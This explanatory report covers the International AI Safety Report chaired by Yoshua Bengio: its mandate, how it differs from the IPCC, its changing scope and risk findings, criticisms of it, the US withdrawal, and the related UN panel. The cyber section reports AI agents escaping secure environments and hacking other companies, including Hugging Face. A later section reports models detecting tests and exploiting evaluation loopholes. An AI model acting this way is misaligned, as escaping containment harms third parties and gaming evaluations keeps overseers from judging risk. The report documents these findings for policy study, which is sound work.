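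Reynolds's argument also assumes that Britain keeps its access if it does not legislate. But in September Britain lost access to Mythos 5.1 because of a request from the White House, even though it had not passed any law. A law could not have prevented that either.

The two sides agree more about international rules. The committee wants both British legislation and a global convention on AI safety. It asked for evidence on how Britain could secure the convention in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Burnham also wants a G20 agreement that year. Both plans need American support, and President Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves.

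## What was Bengio asked to write, and what has the report become?

The UK asked Yoshua Bengio for a summary of existing research on frontier AI, without advice on what governments should do about it. The summary has since become a series, the International AI Safety Report. An interim edition came out in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. China still takes part, but the United States declined to back the latest edition.

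### The terms of reference

The UK Government set out the task in a chair's statement on 2 November 2023. Bengio was to review the latest research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, within a "narrowly defined scope". He would summarise the best existing work and identify priorities for new research, but would not produce new material or make recommendations on policy or regulation. The report had to come out before the next summit, about six months later.

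The UK chose Bengio as chair and provides the secretariat, which organises the work. The secretariat sits in AISI, the institute that tests models, and gives "operational support", according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. Writers, most of them academics, draft the text under Bengio's direction. An expert advisory panel, nominated by the supporting countries and a few international organisations, then comments on the draft.

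Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, for his work on the neural networks behind today's AI. The UK mentioned the prize and his seat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board in its statement, so it probably wanted someone whom both researchers and governments would take seriously.

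### Is it an IPCC for AI?

Sunak said he took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and Bengio also called the IPCC an inspiration in the blog post *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. For both the IPCC's reports and Bengio's, scientists review published research for governments and leave the policy to them. But governments have much less control over Bengio's report than over the IPCC's.

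Britain alone appointed Bengio as chair, whereas the IPCC's 195 member governments elect theirs. The other countries at the summit did agree to support the report. In January 2025 Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) announced that he would stay on as chair for that year and that the UK would keep the secretariat.

Government delegates also approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, so a country that dislikes a sentence can hold it up. No government has that power over Bengio's text. For the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), Bengio tried to reach consensus with the advisory panel, and members who still disagreed could have their objections printed. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes the panel as providing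 "technical feedback only", which the writers used where they thought it appropriate.

Neither the IPCC's findings nor those in Bengio's report bind governments. Countries' climate obligations come from separately negotiated treaties, such as the Paris Agreement. However, governments approve the wording of IPCC summaries, which would make it awkward for them to reject the science later. Bengio's report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the governments supporting it, so a country can nominate a panel member and still dispute any of the findings.

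The looser arrangement has made the report much faster to produce. An IPCC assessment takes five to seven years, while Bengio's group produced its interim edition in six months. If 30 governments had needed to agree on every line, annual publication would probably have been impossible, and the United States and China could have softened passages about their own companies. The drawback is that no government has much of a stake in the result.

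### From "frontier" to "general-purpose" AI

The group published the interim edition in time for the Seoul summit in May 2024. Seventy-five experts worked on it, including nominees of 30 countries, the EU and the UN. By then the "State of the Science" report had become the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and it covered "general-purpose AI". The term "frontier AI" still appeared, but mainly in the glossary, as the phrase used at the Bletchley summit.

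Despite the change of term, Bengio still limited the interim edition to general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced of the time, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3. He left out "narrow" AI, which does one specific task, partly because the group had little time. Some scientific models, such as those that predict the structure of proteins, counted as general-purpose because researchers can adapt them to many other tasks.

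The range of risks grew much more, well beyond the narrow scope the UK had set. Alongside weapons, hacking and loss of control, the report covered bias, privacy, copyright, jobs and the environment. Many of these problems come from the widespread use of AI and can arise even with less capable models.

The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out on 29 January 2025, before the Paris summit, and kept the previous title only as a subtitle. The number of contributors rose to 96, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, now also nominated a panel member. Bengio had kept companies out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest, but he later asked them for evidence because they do much of the research on AI risk. Reviewers of the full edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

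Two "key updates" came out in late 2025. The first, in October, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, in November, covered safeguards and risk management, according to the Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025).

The latest edition, the second full one, was published in February 2026 before a summit in Delhi. More than 100 experts contributed. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", defined as those that arise "at the frontier of AI capabilities", and quoted the Bletchley Declaration in support. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but kept employment and added a section on human autonomy. These changes moved the report back towards its original terms, though it kept its newer name.

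### How the assessment of cyberattacks changed

In May 2024 the writers found "no substantial evidence" that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated hacking. In laboratory experiments, models had solved basic security challenges and broken into a highly insecure website, but had failed at attacks that required several planned steps.

By January 2025 Bengio and the writers described the risk as growing but still limited. They cited a test based on a competition run by DARPA, the research agency of the US military, in which models look for flaws in real software. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, detected 21% of the flaws, and o1, released that September, detected 79%. A Google system had found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. But without guidance, models could not solve hacking challenges that took the best human teams more than 11 minutes,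 and no published system had broken into a real network by itself.

The first key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) includes evidence from the later stages of the DARPA competition. One AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and repaired 61%. These figures are not comparable with the earlier 79% because the tests were different. The update also reports that defenders sometimes had only days to fix a flaw after its disclosure.

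The February 2026 edition contained "strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored hackers were using AI. In one case from November 2025, a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to do 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. Nobody had yet reported a real attack that an AI had carried out alone from start to finish. Bengio and his colleagues were unsure whether AI had made attacks more common or more severe, since better detection could explain part of the recorded increase.

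In less than two years, the evidence had moved from laboratory exercises to real attacks. Much of the newer evidence came from AI companies' own security teams, which can see how customers misuse their models but also choose what to publish. The report marks sources from AI companies with an asterisk, so readers can at least see where the assessment depends on them.

The February findings soon became outdated. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks reported in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (2026) that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and one of the companies that had reviewed the February edition.

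### Biology, and a problem for the testing agreement

The writers also came to see biological weapons as a more serious risk, though on less direct evidence. In May 2024 they saw no strong evidence that AI gave a would-be attacker more help than the internet did. Eight months later they cited OpenAI's finding that evaluators preferred o1's plans for producing biological threats to those of PhD experts 72% of the time. By 2026 several developers had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build a weapon.

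Those companies acted without proof that their models were dangerous, because they could not show that the models were safe. Better evidence is hard to get because laws and treaties restrict research on such weapons. Testers therefore often measure how much a model helps with a similar but harmless task, such as growing a low-risk bacterium. One recent study of this kind found that AI without safeguards gave substantial help, while earlier studies had found little or none. Even with a good plan, a novice would still need the materials and laboratory skills to carry it out.

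In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues also concluded that it had become harder to test models reliably before release, as the other Bletchley agreement intended. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Even when a model does not behave differently during a test, its results do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Governments may therefore learn less from early access to models than the leaders at Bletchley hoped.

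### The main criticisms

The report's findings go out of date quickly. The writers finished the first full edition on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were far better than any earlier model's. Bengio added a note asking readers to bear this in mind throughout. He wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, "including myself", had thought was out of reach until recently.

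The key updates were Bengio's answer to this problem. In the first, he wrote that AI was moving too quickly "for a single yearly publication to keep pace". The updates shorten the delay but cannot remove it, since writers need time to weigh the evidence and reviewers to check it. So the report is more useful for judging how strong the evidence is on a question than for finding out what the newest model can do.

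Another complaint is about how the report handles disagreement. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's representative on the panel, objected that the interim edition's tone was "excessively negative" and could make policymakers think the outlook was bleak whatever they did. Bengio printed this objection at the back of that edition. The tables of contents of the two full editions list no section for differing views, so readers cannot easily tell whether any panel member still had objections.

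The writers report disagreements among experts, which sometimes makes their message less clear. In 2024 they told governments that progress might be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, which is hard to plan around. Bengio promised a better synthesis in later editions, and the 2026 edition added forecasts and four OECD scenarios for AI in 2030. The scenarios still range from stagnation to acceleration, but they give officials something definite to prepare for. The contributors also hold very different views. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could threaten humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of such predictions.

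The ban on recommendations limits the report's practical use. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected. It cannot say which mistake would be worse. Seoighe wanted later editions to cover the range of regulatory approaches as well as technical solutions.

The reply is that countries with very different policies can support a common account of the evidence more easily than a common plan of action. That argument was strong in 2023, when both the United States and China signed up. It is weaker now that the United States has withdrawn its support, even though the report still recommends nothing. The writers have not always kept strictly to the ban on recommendations. In the conclusion of the interim edition, they appealed to the precautionary principle, which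 favours acting against a serious danger before anyone has proved it, to call for urgent efforts to reach agreement and more spending on work to understand and reduce the risks.

Bengio makes recommendations freely outside the report. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, from September 2026, called for governments to license frontier AI and require liability insurance. He also wanted developers to show independent experts that a system was safe before they trained or deployed it. He was already a campaigner when Britain appointed him. In March 2023 he had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

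A chair with such strong views could influence which studies the writers emphasise, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text. The other writers, the panel and the outside reviewers are a check on him, but none can overrule him the way governments can block an IPCC summary. The best test is whether the findings have exaggerated the danger, and on cyberattacks they have not. The writers were cautious in every edition, and AI's abilities then grew faster than their assessments suggested. In 2026 they also concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control altogether, a more reassuring judgement than Bengio's speeches might suggest.

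### The United States drops out

Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce sat on the advisory panel for the interim edition and the first full edition. The panel for the 2026 edition had nominees from 29 countries. The United States was the only country to have left since January 2025, and Bengio confirmed that it had declined to back the new edition. The October 2025 update still referred to 30 countries, without listing them, so the United States may have decided late in the process.

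The loss of US government support had little effect on who worked on the report. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and MIT helped to write the 2026 edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among its reviewers. The loss was political, because most frontier developers are American and the government with the most power over them no longer supports the shared account of the risks.

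China was never part of the Bletchley testing agreement, but it still nominates a member of the report's panel. The United States joined both agreements but has since left the one on the report, which required less of it than the testing agreement did.

### A second panel at the United Nations

Bengio now also co-chairs a similar body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel released its first assessment on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a second meeting in New York in May 2027.

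The UN panel has a wider mandate than Bengio's report, which deals with the risks of the most capable general-purpose models and how to manage them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* also covers AI's opportunities and effects in seven areas, including health, education, agriculture, the economy, human rights and culture.

Individual governments and organisations nominate the advisers to Bengio's report, and Britain chose its chair. The UN General Assembly, by contrast, appoints the 40 members of the UN panel, who come from all five of the UN's regional groups and serve in a personal capacity. This gives the panel a better claim to speak to the whole world, including the many countries that were not at Bletchley.

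The two bodies duplicate some work. Both assess AI's capabilities, security risks and safeguards, and both warn governments that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. The UN panel's release was more urgent in tone, at least in Bengio's contribution. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted him as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

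Bengio and colleagues tried to limit the overlap by narrowing the 2026 edition, and gave the UN panel as one of their reasons. Bengio's report no longer covers the environment, for example, but the UN panel does. The division makes sense as long as Bengio's report covers frontier risks in more technical detail than a panel with seven subjects can. Having the same person chair both should make them easier to coordinate, but governments looking for a second opinion will get one from a body led by the same person.
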